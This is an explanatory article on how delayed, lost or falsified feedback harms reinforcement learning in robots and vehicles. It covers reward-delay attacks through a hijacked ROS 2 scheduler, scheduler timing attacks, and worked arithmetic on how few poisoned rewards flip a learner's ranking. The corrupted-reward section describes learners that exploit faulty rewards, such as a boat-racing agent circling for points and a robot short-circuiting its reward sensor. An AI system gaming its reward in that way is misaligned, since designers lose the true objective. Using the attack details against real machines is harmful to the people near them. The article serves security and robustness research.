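# Delayed and Corrupted Feedback in Reinforcement Learning for Robots and Vehicles

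## How robots and vehicles learn from feedback

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and reward. The controller receives an observation, takes an action, and gets a number that scores the result. A learning algorithm then adjusts the controller so that actions with good scores become more likely. The method's best-known early successes were in games, where the score is correct and arrives on time. Engineers now apply it to drones, robot arms and cars, where the score can be late or wrong.

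Robots and vehicles of this kind are cyber-physical systems, meaning machines or installations in which software senses and controls a physical process. *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), published by the US standards institute NIST, includes in its definition that such systems fulfil "time-sensitive functions". It distinguishes two timing requirements. The first is a limit on latency, the time between a sensor's measurement and when the data become available to the system. The second is an accurate timestamp, which software needs to work out how old a measurement is.

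### Driving as a decision process

Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, trained a small electric car to follow its lane on a 250-metre stretch of road, with a safety driver on board to take over when it strayed. Their car makes a good running example because they set out the whole task as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form of a reinforcement learning problem. It has five parts:

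- **States.** A state describes the situation at one moment. For the car it was the image from a single forward-facing camera, plus the measured speed and steering angle.
- **Actions.** The car's policy (the learned rule that turns observations into actions) put out a steering position between −1 and 1 and a target speed in km/h. A conventional controller turned the target speed into throttle.
- **Transition probabilities.** These give the chance that action a in state s leads to a next state s′. Nobody wrote them down for the car; the mechanics of the vehicle and the road fixed them.
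- **Reward.** The car earned its forward speed at every step until an episode (one run along the road) ended in a driving error. Added up, that is the distance it covered before something went wrong.
- **Discount factor.** This number between 0 and 1, written γ, shrinks later rewards. Kendall and colleagues used 0.9. At about ten decisions a second, a reward one second ahead then counts for 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of an immediate one, and a reward five seconds ahead for about half a percent.

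The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ is the next, and so on.

Under the Markov assumption, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains it, the current state holds everything the controller needs for its decision, so information about the past adds nothing. Real machines seldom meet this assumption exactly. One photograph of a road does not show how fast the car is going, so it helps to supply the speed separately. Kendall and colleagues acknowledged that in theory the state should summarize all earlier observations, but found the latest one good enough for lane following. Other missing information is harder to supply. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) points out that a robot usually has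 no measurement of the wear on its own joints or of whether a sensor has started to malfunction.

The usual scheme also assumes that the environment does not change while the controller selects an action, as Ramstedt and Pal (2019) explain in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*. This assumption suits chess, but a moving car changes position during the computation. Researchers have often avoided the problem by pausing the simulator or making the computation fast enough to ignore.

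### What the Q-learning update joins together

Q-learning is among the simplest reinforcement learning methods. It keeps a number Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, an estimate of the total discounted reward for taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it corrects one of these numbers. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, give a rule that comes to this:

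Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the state that followed. The maximum is taken over every action b available in s′, so γ max Q(s′, b) is the discounted value of the best continuation under current estimates. Adding r gives a new estimate of Q(s, a). The bracketed term is this new estimate minus the old one, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that difference by which the update changes Q(s, a).

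In a made-up example, the car is drifting right and correctly steers left. The old estimate for that action is 5, the reward is 1, the best next value is 6, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The fresh estimate is 1 + 5.4 = 6.4, the gap is 1.4, and the stored value rises to 5.14. If the car instead receives a delayed penalty of −1 because a wheel touched the line a moment earlier, the fresh estimate is 4.4 and the gap is −0.6. The stored value then falls to 4.94, even though steering left was correct.

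The formula doesn't guard against this. It treats the state, action, reward and next state as if they belonged to one instant, and it includes no timing information to check whether they do. *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Feng and colleagues, 2022) calls this an assumption of synchrony and presents attacks on it that change only when rewards arrive.

Q-learning can tolerate some kinds of disorder in its feedback. Watkins and Dayan proved that its estimates converge to the correct values with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the method keeps one table entry per state and action, the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates for each pair shrink so that their sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite. Rewards may be random, provided that their average depends only on the current state and action, and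 the experiences need not follow one another in sequence. The proof therefore allows ordinary noise and the shuffling of whole records. It no longer applies if a reward moves from its own record into another, because the average reward then depends on some earlier state and action. Learning may still succeed in that case, and experiments are needed to measure how much it suffers.

The car used a more elaborate method, with neural networks instead of the table, but it learned from the same record of state, action, reward and next state, plus a flag for the end of an episode. It stored these records in a buffer and trained on them repeatedly, picking those with the largest prediction errors most often. If a record contains a reward that belongs to another one, its prediction error will often be large, so this method may well replay it more than correct records.

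### Training, use and the simulator

A learned controller passes through three phases, which *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* (Huang, Huang and Zhu, 2021) calls training, testing and execution. In training, the algorithm changes the policy. In testing, engineers measure how well it performs, and in execution it does its job. The car's software explicitly separated training from testing. In a training run, it optimised the policy and added random noise to the policy's commands for exploration. In a test run, it sent the commands unaltered.

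A frozen policy is one whose parameters no longer change once it is in use. It still needs observations at every step, so a late camera image can send a car the wrong way. Rewards no longer affect it, but if the rewards were wrong during training, the policy keeps what it learned from them. Some systems keep learning while in use, so both observations and rewards continue to affect them.

A robot or vehicle can learn in a simulator, on the real machine, or from stored records of earlier operation. Kendall and colleagues used the first two. They built a driving simulator with randomly generated country roads and varied weather, where the software reliably learned to follow the lane within ten episodes. They then used the settings that had worked, such as the discount factor, on the real car, but the policy started again from random values and learned on board.

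In the simulator, an episode ended when the car left the lane, which the program could compute exactly, but on the road it ended when the safety driver judged the car past recovery and took control. Part of the reward signal therefore depended on the driver's judgment and reaction time. The driver also had an "undo" command to discard episodes that ended for reasons other than bad driving, most often because someone else wanted to use the road, so that the algorithm would not count them as driving errors.

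Simulators also tend to be cleaner than real machines in other ways. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe the typical simulator as having full visibility, no latency and no consequences for bad actions. Training a policy in a simulator and freezing it before installation protects the training from faults on the road, but the policy may then receive its first delayed observation in traffic.

### Three channels and how they fail

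Huang and colleagues distinguish three signals between a learned controller and the world. The controller receives observations and rewards through what engineers can call feedback channels, and it sends commands through the action channel. Any of the three signals can be late, missing or wrong.

Observation delay is the time between a physical state occurring and the controller receiving a measurement of it. If the delay is d steps, the observation at time t is o(t) = s(t − d), in the notation of Alves Neto's survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026). Action delay is the time between choosing an action and its taking effect, so the next state depends on s(t) and on a(t − d), the command chosen d steps earlier. Delays can arise when a sensor or motor updates at a low rate, or when a safety check holds up a command before it reaches the motor. Dulac-Arnold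 and colleagues also mention a robot vehicle whose brakes responded with a considerable lag. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a thesis, reports that one group of experimenters found delay in observing or acting to be one of the two main obstacles to learning on a real robot, along with the choice of action space.

The faster a vehicle moves, the farther it travels during a delay. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), it covers 3 metres in 100 milliseconds. The same thesis quotes a similar delay, about 100 milliseconds, for motion signals to get from the human eye to the higher visual areas of the brain. Whether 3 metres matters depends on the task. A car whose heading is off by two degrees drifts about 10 centimetres sideways over that distance, which a lane can usually accommodate. A car that has to brake for an obstacle loses 3 metres of stopping distance, or 6 if the brakes add another 100 milliseconds.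 For the learning algorithm, the number of time steps in the delay depends on how often the controller acts, so 100 milliseconds is one step at ten decisions a second and ten steps at a hundred.

A robot's software has to compute the reward, but this channel is less visible than the others because people tend to think of the reward as given. For lane following, as Sarkar and colleagues note, the reward may come from the vehicle's angle and position in the lane, which the software estimates from camera and location data. A dirty lens can therefore corrupt both the observation and the reward. Reward delay here means that a reward arrives after the step that earned it, so the algorithm may credit it to another step. This differs from a task that gives rewards late by design, such as a board game that rewards only winning. In the game, the reward reaches the algorithm on the right step, and the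 γ max Q(s′, b) term passes its value back to earlier moves over many updates.

Variable delays are harder to handle than constant ones. If the delay is constant, the designer knows how old each measurement is and can allow for it. If the delay varies, which is called jitter, the designer no longer knows this, and measurements can arrive out of order. Suppose a camera captures a frame every 100 milliseconds. If one frame takes 250 milliseconds to arrive and the next takes 50, the later frame arrives first, and a controller that processes frames in order of arrival will register the car as jumping backwards. Accurate timestamps would reveal the correct order but would not shorten the delay.

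Loss means that a signal never arrives. When a network drops an observation, the controller must act on the last one it received or on a guess. Losing a command also damages learning, because the record contains the command that the policy chose, while the car did something else.

False values are signals that arrive on time but are wrong, such as readings from a worn or badly calibrated sensor, or a forged satellite position. Delay can have the same effect, because a controller that receives an old position without a timestamp cannot tell that it is out of date.

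### Faults and attacks

Every failure above can happen by accident, and an attacker can cause most of them on purpose. Congestion and jamming both drop packets. Low sun can blind a camera, and Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who uses lasers to blind a car's cameras one after another. The controller's inputs may look the same whether the failure is an accident or an attack.

An attacker can choose when to act, such as when the car reaches a bend, whereas a fault occurs without regard to its effect. Engineers can therefore measure how often a fault occurs and test against that rate. To say anything definite about an attack, researchers specify a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what they can change, and what they want. An attacker may want the car to drive badly in general or to learn one particular wrong action in one particular place, which is harder to achieve.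 The best-studied method is reward poisoning, which means altering reward values during training to change the learned policy.

The effect of false observations also depends on when they occur. During training, they can produce a bad policy. During testing, they can make a bad policy look sound, so that engineers approve it. During execution, they cause wrong actions for as long as they last but don't change a frozen policy. An attacker can also change the physical environment without tampering with any of the three channels. Huang and colleagues cite work in which an adversary steers a learned driving policy by moving obstacles on the road, while every sensor reading remains true.

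### Where opinions divide

Researchers draw different conclusions from these facts. Some regard feedback as a dependency that an attacker can exploit, and want guarantees about its timing and about how much of the reward can be false. Others treat delay as a modelling problem with known solutions, mainly the augmented state, which combines the last known state with the actions taken since. Others argue that freezing a policy before use limits the danger, because bad rewards can then no longer change it. Some engineers would rather not depend on the learned controller at all, so they add a separate runtime monitor to check its actions and a simpler fallback controller that takes over when the monitor intervenes. A designer can hold several of these views at once. The disagreements are about whether learning takes place in a simulator, in a supervised trial or in daily service, how much a trained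 controller's performance drops when its feedback is late or false, and whether the safeguards still work when they rely on the same sensors and networks as the controller.

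## The view that reward timing is a security weakness

Sarkar and colleagues describe an attacker who delays rewards but, unlike a reward poisoner, never changes their values. The learner receives only rewards it earned, but because they arrive late, it credits them to the wrong actions. Sarkar and colleagues argue that this is enough to ruin training and that robot software allows it.

### How a scheduler can move a reward

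A computer game returns its score with the next picture. On a robot, the program that computes the reward from sensor data shares a processor with many other programs, and a scheduler decides when each one runs. If the scheduler delays the reward computation for step 10 until after that for step 12, the rewards arrive in the wrong order. A learner that assumes rewards arrive in step with actions, as the Q-learning update does, pairs each action with the next reward it receives.

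Sarkar and colleagues assume that the attacker has taken over the scheduler and can delay any reward by up to a fixed number of steps, δ. The attacker can also read the learner's memory but cannot write to it. Their example of exposed software is ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), a widely used open-source framework that passes messages among a robot's programs and decides when they run. Developers can replace its scheduling component, the executor, with their own. An intruder could do the same, and the owner might not notice for a long time if the new executor behaved plausibly. The intruder could read memory through a side channel, inferring a program's data from traces such as its use of the processor's cache. Writing to another program's memory is usually much harder because the operating system keeps processes apart, so the intruder has a reason to attack the timing of rewards instead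 of their values.

Anyone who controls the scheduler could do cruder harm, such as stopping the steering program, but people would notice that at once. A late reward does not interfere with the steering directly, and its effect appears only in what the car has learned.

### Two goals and two sets of rules

In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants a policy that collects as little reward as possible, while in a targeted attack the attacker wants the policy to choose particular actions in particular states and doesn't care what it does elsewhere.

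Sarkar and colleagues also vary what the attacker can do undetected. In a reward-delay attack, the attacker stores recent rewards and can release them in any order or discard them. In a reward-shifting attack, the learner has secure timestamps and notices any reward that arrives out of sequence, so the attacker can only hold rewards back or drop them. Suppose the store holds the rewards for steps 1 to 5. A reward-delay attacker could release 3, then 1, then 5. A reward-shifting attacker could release 1, 3 and 5, but could not release 2 after 3.

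Choosing which reward to release is a reinforcement learning problem, so the researchers trained a second neural network to do it. Its inputs were the learner's current Q-values, the learner's latest record and the stored rewards. The attacker cares about the quality of the final policy, which is unknown until training ends, so the researchers gave the network a substitute score at every step. For untargeted attacks, the score was high when the next update would move the learner towards actions with low current Q-values. For targeted attacks, the network gained a point if the update brought the learner's preferences closer to the target policy and lost one if it moved them further away.

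They also wrote a simple rule for targeted attacks. In a target state, the attacker releases the highest stored reward if the learner currently prefers the action the attacker wants, and the lowest if it prefers another. In all other states, the attacker releases a stored reward at random.

### What happened in Pong and Breakout

The learner was a Double DQN, a neural-network form of Q-learning that uses a second network to reduce overestimates. It played two Atari games, Pong and Breakout, with δ normally 8 steps. Sarkar and colleagues also ran two baseline attacks that involve no learning: a random baseline, which releases any reward from the store, and a fixed-delay baseline, which delivers every reward exactly δ steps late.

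Ordinary training worked well in both games. Under the optimised untargeted attack, the learned policy scored nearly −21 in Pong, which means losing almost every point, and nearly zero in Breakout. The random and fixed-delay baselines did about as much damage. For robots this is probably the most important finding in the paper, because a fixed delay requires no skill or access to memory, and a slow vision program could cause one without any attacker. The experiment can't show how much the optimisation adds, because the baselines alone brought scores close to the minimum. Raising δ to 16 made the attack only very slightly stronger, probably for the same reason.

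The researchers then used mistimed rewards to further train networks that already played well. Scores fell roughly exponentially as training continued, and the naive baselines were again as effective as the optimised attack. A good starting policy therefore gave no lasting protection to a system that kept learning.

Targeted attacks were harder. The attacker tried to make the learner stay still in states where a well-trained network would have moved. The optimised attack succeeded much more often than the best baseline, and its success rate rose during training, while the baselines stayed near chance or got slightly worse. The simple rule also worked very well. Both successful methods relied on knowing which action the learner currently preferred, so the assumption that the attacker can read memory matters for targeted attacks.

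Timestamps that protected the order of rewards did little to help. The untargeted attack still held the policy to about −20 in Pong and far below its normal score in Breakout. It now did noticeably more damage than random shifting, and the gap grew with training, so the timestamps may have slightly weakened random shifting. The targeted attack also outperformed random shifting in both games.

### Why a short delay can erase credit

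A hypothetical example shows how a learner can learn nothing from true rewards. A learner repeatedly chooses between action A, which earns 1, and action B, which earns 0. Each reward arrives one step late, so the learner credits it to the next action. Suppose the learner repeats its last action with probability p and uses both actions equally often in the long run.

When the learner takes A, its previous action was also A with probability p. The average reward it records for A is therefore p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. For B, the average is 1 − p. The true gap between the actions is 1, but the learned gap is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. With a delay of d steps, the learned gap is (2p − 1)ᵈ by the same reasoning.

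| Chance of repeating the last action | Learned gap, 1 step late | 2 steps late | 8 steps late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.36 | 0.02 |

At p = 0.9, a one-step delay is a minor problem, but an eight-step delay shrinks the gap to a sixth of its size. If the rewards are noisy, finding a gap that small takes about 35 times as much data as finding the full gap. At p = 0.5, the two actions look identical however long the learner trains. Below 0.5, a one-step delay makes the worse action look better. A learner that begins by choosing between two actions at random starts at exactly 0.5, so it has nothing to learn from. A car on a straight road makes almost the same steering choice many times in a row, so it is much closer to the top row.

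The learner in the example has no states, so it can't pass value back to earlier actions through the term γ max Q(s′, b), as real learners can. If the state shows the previous action, the learner finds that the state "just took A" brings a reward of 1 whatever it does next, and it passes that value back to A. The learned gap is then γ times the true gap, or 0.9 when γ is 0.9, and p no longer matters as long as the learner tries every action in every state often enough. With a delay of eight steps, the state would have to show the last eight actions, and the gap would be 0.9⁸, or 0.43. Designers who know the delay can include these actions in the state, since Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003), in *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection*, showed that costs may arrive late if the calculation discounts them properly.

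A network playing Pong failed to recover any credit under a fixed delay of eight steps, although by this reasoning it should have recovered some, because the picture shows where the ball and the paddles are. The reason is unclear. It may be because the ball leaves the screen after each point, so eight steps later the picture looks much the same whoever won, apart from the score at the top.

### Late rewards and unlabelled rewards

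A reward that arrives late but still carries a label for the step that earned it does far less harm. *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) proved this for delays of any length that an adversary fixes in advance. The learner receives the costs of each episode late, but together with the record of that episode. With full information about costs, the bound on regret, the total shortfall compared with the best policy, grows as √(K + D), where K is the number of episodes and D is the sum of all the delays. If the costs of every episode arrive ten episodes late, D is about 10K, and the bound is about 3.3 times as large as with no delay. The shortfall per episode still shrinks towards zero as K grows.

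*Reinforcement Learning with Delayed, Composite, and Partially Anonymous Reward* (Mondal and Aggarwal, 2023) studies a learner that sees how much delayed reward each state has brought in, but not which of the actions taken there earned it. In problems without states, as Mondal and Aggarwal explain, a learner can hold one action for longer and longer stretches, which pushes p towards 1 in the invented example. A robot can't hold its state still in the same way, so their algorithm commits to a single action for each state throughout a stretch of training. Its regret bound is the usual one plus a term of order d(SA)³, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and d reflects the length of the delays. The extra term doesn't grow with time, so the learner eventually overcomes the delay.

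This result doesn't rule out the attack. The cube of the number of states is far too large to be useful for a controller that sees camera images. The proof also assumes that delays follow a fixed statistical pattern, but an attacker who watches the learner can choose each delay in response. And the attack removes the whole label, leaving what Mondal and Aggarwal call full anonymity, which they describe as notoriously difficult to analyse.

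### What timestamps can repair

The timestamp check in the Atari experiments used only the order of the rewards. If a timestamp also records when the camera took the image behind a reward, the learner can find its record of what it did at that moment and add the reward to it, however late the reward arrives. The attacker could then no longer move a reward to another action, and could only drop rewards or delay them until the learner stopped waiting. Q-learning accepts records in any order, so random losses would only slow it down. Selective losses would still be dangerous when rewards vary by chance, because an attacker who discards the good results of one action makes that action look worse than it is. Sarkar and colleagues did not test this stronger defence, but they suggest that keeping states and rewards synchronised will often need hardware support.

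Existing robot software often makes even the simpler check difficult. In *An Empirical Study of Performance Interference*, Li, Wang and colleagues examined 241 timing problems that developers had reported in eight open-source projects for robots and vehicles. Developers often failed to pass timestamps from one processing stage to the next. In 24% of the problems, the software enforced no timing requirement. In 34% the requirement was incomplete, and in 42% it was complete but the software didn't enforce it effectively. One example closely resembles reward shifting. ORB-SLAM2, a program that works out a vehicle's position, checks that its motion-sensor readings fall between two camera frames but doesn't detect missing readings.

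Timestamps also depend on the accuracy of the clock. According to *SoK* (2025), a study of how far digital clocks can be trusted, an insider could use a laser to change the frequency of the quartz crystal that times an industrial controller, without leaving digital traces. This requires physical access, which most attackers lack.

A compromised operating system is a more likely problem, and hardware can help with it. Many processors offer a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents the operating system cannot read or alter. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Demo* that the usual designs protect a program's secrecy and integrity but don't guarantee that it runs on time. Their system, RT-TEE, adds that guarantee. *Ringmaster* (2026) describes a related design in which protected programs keep running on a minimal system of their own when the main operating system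 stops serving them. On a drone's small computer, it reduced data throughput by at most 3%. A designer could put the reward computation and its timestamps inside such an environment, which would take them out of the control of the scheduler that the reward-delay attack relies on.

### From two games to a robot's software

The direct evidence for reward-delay attacks still appears to come only from tests of one family of algorithms on these two Atari games. Nobody seems to have published a replication, a defence designed specifically against these attacks, or a test on continuous control, where actions are quantities such as steering angles and motor torques.

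The results might not carry over to robots and vehicles. In Pong, the reward is zero except when someone wins a point, so any delay moves that reward to a step that should have none. Many rewards for robots change gradually. If a car's reward is its forward speed, and it travels at 5 m/s, accelerates at 2 m/s² and makes ten decisions a second, it gains 0.2 m/s between decisions, so a reward that is one step late is only 4% off. But the difference in reward between good and bad steering is also small over one step, so even a small error could hide it, and a penalty for leaving the road is as abrupt as a lost point. Only an experiment could show whether these problems outweigh the benefit of gradual rewards.

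Rewards can be mistimed in ROS 2 even without an attacker. ROS 2 programs consist of callbacks, functions that run when a message arrives or a timer expires. According to *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (Casini, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the default executor makes a list of the callbacks that are ready, runs each one to completion, and only then checks for new ones. A reward message that arrives just after the executor has made its list must wait until the whole list is finished. Each callback can appear on the list only once, so if three reward messages arrive during that wait, the next round handles only one of them.

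When the computer keeps up with its messages, this makes little difference. When it falls behind, the executor takes the different message streams in turn instead of in order of arrival, according to the ROS 2 documentation's *Executors* page. Rewards and images can then get out of sync. The page says the standard single- and multi-threaded executors are unsuitable for real-time applications, partly because developers cannot explicitly control the order of callbacks. A newer executor handles events first come, first served, but does not limit the length of its queue. An overloaded robot could therefore receive every reward in the right order but with growing delays, which an order check would not catch. Casini and colleagues also review many replacement executors with more predictable timing. Engineers can therefore fix the timing by using the freedom to replace the executor, which Sarkar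 and colleagues count as a weakness.

Research on ordinary control software gives some idea of how well timing attacks that work in simulation would work on hardware. *Butterfly Attack* (Mahfouzi, Aminifar and colleagues, 2019) introduced an attack that works by giving a critical program more processor time. In its example, a positioning program has priority and runs for 10 milliseconds in every 15, while a motor controller needs 5 milliseconds in every 30. The controller always has to wait for the positioning program, so it finishes exactly 15 milliseconds after joining the queue. The attacker blocks some of the positioning program's messages, so that it runs only once every 60 milliseconds. The controller then finishes sometimes after 5 milliseconds and sometimes after 15. Its shortest delay falls from 15 to 5, but its jitter, the difference between its longest and shortest delays, rises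 from 0 to 10. For this motor, stability is guaranteed if the shortest delay plus 1.13 times the jitter is at most 15.06. The attack raised that sum from 15 to 16.3, and the simulated motor became unstable. In a second simulation, jamming three out of four satellite-positioning messages destabilised a quadcopter.

Baruah, Ekberg and colleagues (2023), in *Who's Afraid of Butterflies?*, tried the attack on a real ground vehicle and a real drone, and it largely failed. On the ground vehicle, the average error in sideways acceleration rose by 6.3%, but the vehicle kept to its path. On the drone, the positioning task took about 57 microseconds in every 20 milliseconds, whereas the original simulation had assumed 4 milliseconds in every 5, so blocking the task freed almost no processor time. The drone's software also sent its motor commands before it ran the positioning task, so the task barely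 affected them. The researchers also found a simple remedy, which is for engineers to check stability on the assumption that other tasks may run less often than planned.

Other timing attacks have worked on hardware. The survey *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) describes Chronos, a 2021 attack in which programs without special privileges compete for shared resources and make drones and autonomous vehicles lose control. Li and colleagues used the same principle against a real robot arm that was fetching a drinks can. Their hostile program had a lower priority than every other task and no access to other programs' memory. By competing for the processor's cache at the right moments, it delayed a ROS timer by more than two seconds. Two stages of the arm's motion planning then ran at once and mixed up their inputs, and the arm hit the table. Harmless programs can also cause interference.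 *On the Necessity of Real-Time Principles in GPU-Driven Autonomous Robots* (Ali, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which a drone flying fast through a forest crashed when tasks unrelated to flight took up too much of its computer's time.

These experiments make part of the threat model more plausible. An attacker may not need to take over the scheduler, because an unprivileged program on the same computer can sometimes delay other programs. *ScheduLeak* (Chen, Mohan and colleagues, 2018) recovered the timing of critical tasks through a side channel in the scheduler, so such a program can also learn when to attack. But the targeted attacks on rewards require reading the current values of a neural network, which is far harder than learning a schedule. The untargeted attacks look more realistic because random and fixed delays worked without that knowledge. Much of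 this evidence comes from one group. Ning Zhang of Washington University in St. Louis co-wrote the reward-delay paper, Chronos, the robot-arm study and the failed Butterfly replication.

Control software also has defences that a learner may lack. Li and colleagues found that crude, long delays often triggered a fail-safe, such as code that stops a small wheeled robot when its sensor data are out of date. Most of the robot software they examined filtered out occasional errors, so an attack had to cause several in a row. These checks monitor the data used to move the robot, which do not include rewards, so they would not react to a late reward. Researchers could test how much this matters without hacking, by training a real robot with its rewards a fixed number of steps late, then repeating the run with timestamps that match each reward to its action.

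## The view that learning needs limits on reward corruption

A timestamp can match a late reward to the action that earned it, but it can't show whether the reward's value is correct. A worn sensor, a software bug or an attacker can produce a false reward that arrives on time. Some researchers conclude that no guarantees about a learned policy are possible without first limiting how much of its reward may be false. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) formalized this argument mathematically. The argument has since become more pressing for robots, because their rewards now often come from AI models that make mistakes.

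### True reward and observed reward

Everitt and colleagues extend the Markov decision process by giving every state s two rewards. The true reward r(s) is what the designers want, and the observed reward r̂(s) is what the learner receives. A corruption function c connects them:

r̂(s) = c(s, r(s))

Where the feedback works, c returns the true value unchanged. In the paper's invented example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so c returns the maximum reward of 1 there, whatever the true value. The paper also cites a real case from a boat-racing game, in which a program learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets over and over. It lost every race but scored about 20% higher than a winning strategy.

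The learner sees only the observed rewards, but its designers judge it by the true rewards, so its regret is the true reward it loses. Its worst-case regret is the largest regret across all the environments it might face.

The no-free-lunch theorem assumes a finite number of states, evenly spaced rewards from 0 to 1, and a learner that can't rule out any true reward function or any corruption function. Under these assumptions, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst possible policy.

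The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, which replaces every true reward r with 1 − r and adjusts the corruption function so that the observed rewards stay the same. Suppose that over 100 steps in the original environment, the best policy earns a true total of 90 and the worst earns 10. The learner behaves identically in both environments because its observations are the same. If it earns G in the original, it earns 100 − G in the mirror image, where the best possible total is again 90. Its regrets are therefore 90 − G and G − 10. These add up to 80, so at least one of them is 40 or more, which is at least half the worst possible policy's regret of 80.

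Everitt and colleagues call the theorem unsurprising, since it allows observed rewards to be unrelated to true ones. No real sensor is that unreliable. The theorem is useful because it shows that a designer must state which kinds of corruption can't happen.

### Assumptions that make learning possible

The main assumption is that some states are safe, such as those in a laboratory where engineers have checked the feedback, and that at most q of the other states are corrupt. This isn't enough for an ordinary learner, which may settle in a corrupt state and earn almost no true reward, even if it can reach every state, stay wherever it likes and find high rewards in many places. A more careful learner that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one can fail in the same way. Both learn about a state's reward only by visiting that state, so they can't discover that a reward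 of 1 observed there is false.

One remedy is to let the learner get information about a state's reward while it is in other states. For example, a person in the kitchen could tell the robot that standing in the shower is worthless. Everitt and colleagues proved that a learner that can reach every state will find all the true rewards in a finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. In the second case, a majority vote is always right because at most q of the reports can be false. The theorem is about states, but the same count applies to sensors. If at most one of a car's three independent speed sensors is wrong, the other two can outvote it.

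"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" suggests quantilisation when the only feedback is the reward itself. The learner picks at random among the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of going to the state with the highest. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and high rewards are common, the average regret per step is at most about 0.06. In a small grid world with one corrupt tile, Q-learning collected an observed reward of about 0.92 per step but a true reward of about 0.01. With four good tiles, the best quantilising learner earned a true reward of 0.77. With only one good tile, it earned 0.38 at best, and 0.05 at the threshold that the theory recommends. The method therefore needs good outcomes to outnumber corrupt ones, and its general version requires far too much data and computation for practical use.

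### How little poisoning can suffice

Huang and colleagues reviewed reward-poisoning attacks, which falsify only the reward values, and concluded that very little effort can be enough to make a learner adopt a harmful policy.

Suppose a learner ranks two actions by their average reward. Action A always gives a reward of 1.0, and B always gives 0.8. If an attacker replaces a share x of B's rewards with 10, B's average becomes 0.8(1 − x) + 10x = 0.8 + 9.2x. This exceeds 1.0 when x is greater than 0.2/9.2, so corrupting about 2.2% of B's rewards makes the learner rank B above A.

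If the learner rejects every reward outside the range 0 to 1, raising B's rewards is no longer enough, because changing them all to 1 only makes B's average equal to A's. An attacker who can alter both actions' rewards can replace a share x of A's with 0 and the same share of B's with 1. The averages are then 1 − x for A and 0.8 + 0.2x for B, so B's is higher only when x exceeds one in six. Attacking A alone requires changing more than one in five of its rewards. If the learner tries both actions equally often, this can be as few as just over one in ten of all rewards, which is fewer than attacking both requires.

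Early false rewards do the most damage. When the learner has tried each action ten times, three false zeros are enough to make A look worse. If the learner then mostly stops trying A, it may take a long time to discover the mistake.

Corruption-robust algorithms are designed to recover from a limited number of false rewards. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) gives a guarantee for contextual bandits, which are problems where the learner sees a situation, chooses an action and receives a reward, and its choice doesn't affect the next situation. An adversary chooses in advance at most C of the T rounds and may falsify the rewards in them. With high probability, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the total regret is then at most of the order of

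√( T · D · (C + log|F|) )

where |F| is the number of reward functions that the learner considers and D measures the complexity of the problem. The situations must come from a fixed distribution, and results of this kind usually also assume that the correct reward function is among those considered.

If C stays fixed, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as training continues. If the adversary corrupts a fixed share of the rounds, C grows in proportion to T and the bound on the average levels off, at about 0.1 × √D when the share is 1%. The algorithm uses C to set how much it explores, so the designer has to supply a limit on the corruption before training starts.

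Other guarantees have similar conditions. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) covers problems like the two-action example if the learning rate is below Δ/(r* − Δ), where r* is the best action's average reward and Δ is its lead over the next best. In the example this limit is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, but a designer would have to know or guess Δ, which the learner is supposed to find. For tasks with many steps, *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) proves a bound that grows with the fourth power of the number of states. This bound is far too loose to be useful for a controller that takes camera images as input.

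### Robots whose rewards come from AI models

Few robot tasks come with a program that can check exactly whether the robot succeeded. Engineers therefore increasingly give the instruction and a video of the attempt to a vision-language model, an AI model that takes in images and text, and use its output as the reward. Some of these reward models are success classifiers, which label the attempt a success or a failure, and others score progress.

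In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) had 22 models score 2,831 robot episodes from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion) and compared those scores with human-verified ones. RoboReward 8B, which they trained for this task, had the lowest average error, at 0.67 points. GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose model from 2025, was close at 0.69, and the worst model averaged 1.61.

They then trained a real robot arm with different sources of reward and tested each policy 20 times per task:

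| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics, had an average error of 0.91 points on a five-point scale. A quarter-point difference in average error was thus associated with a large difference in what the robot learned.

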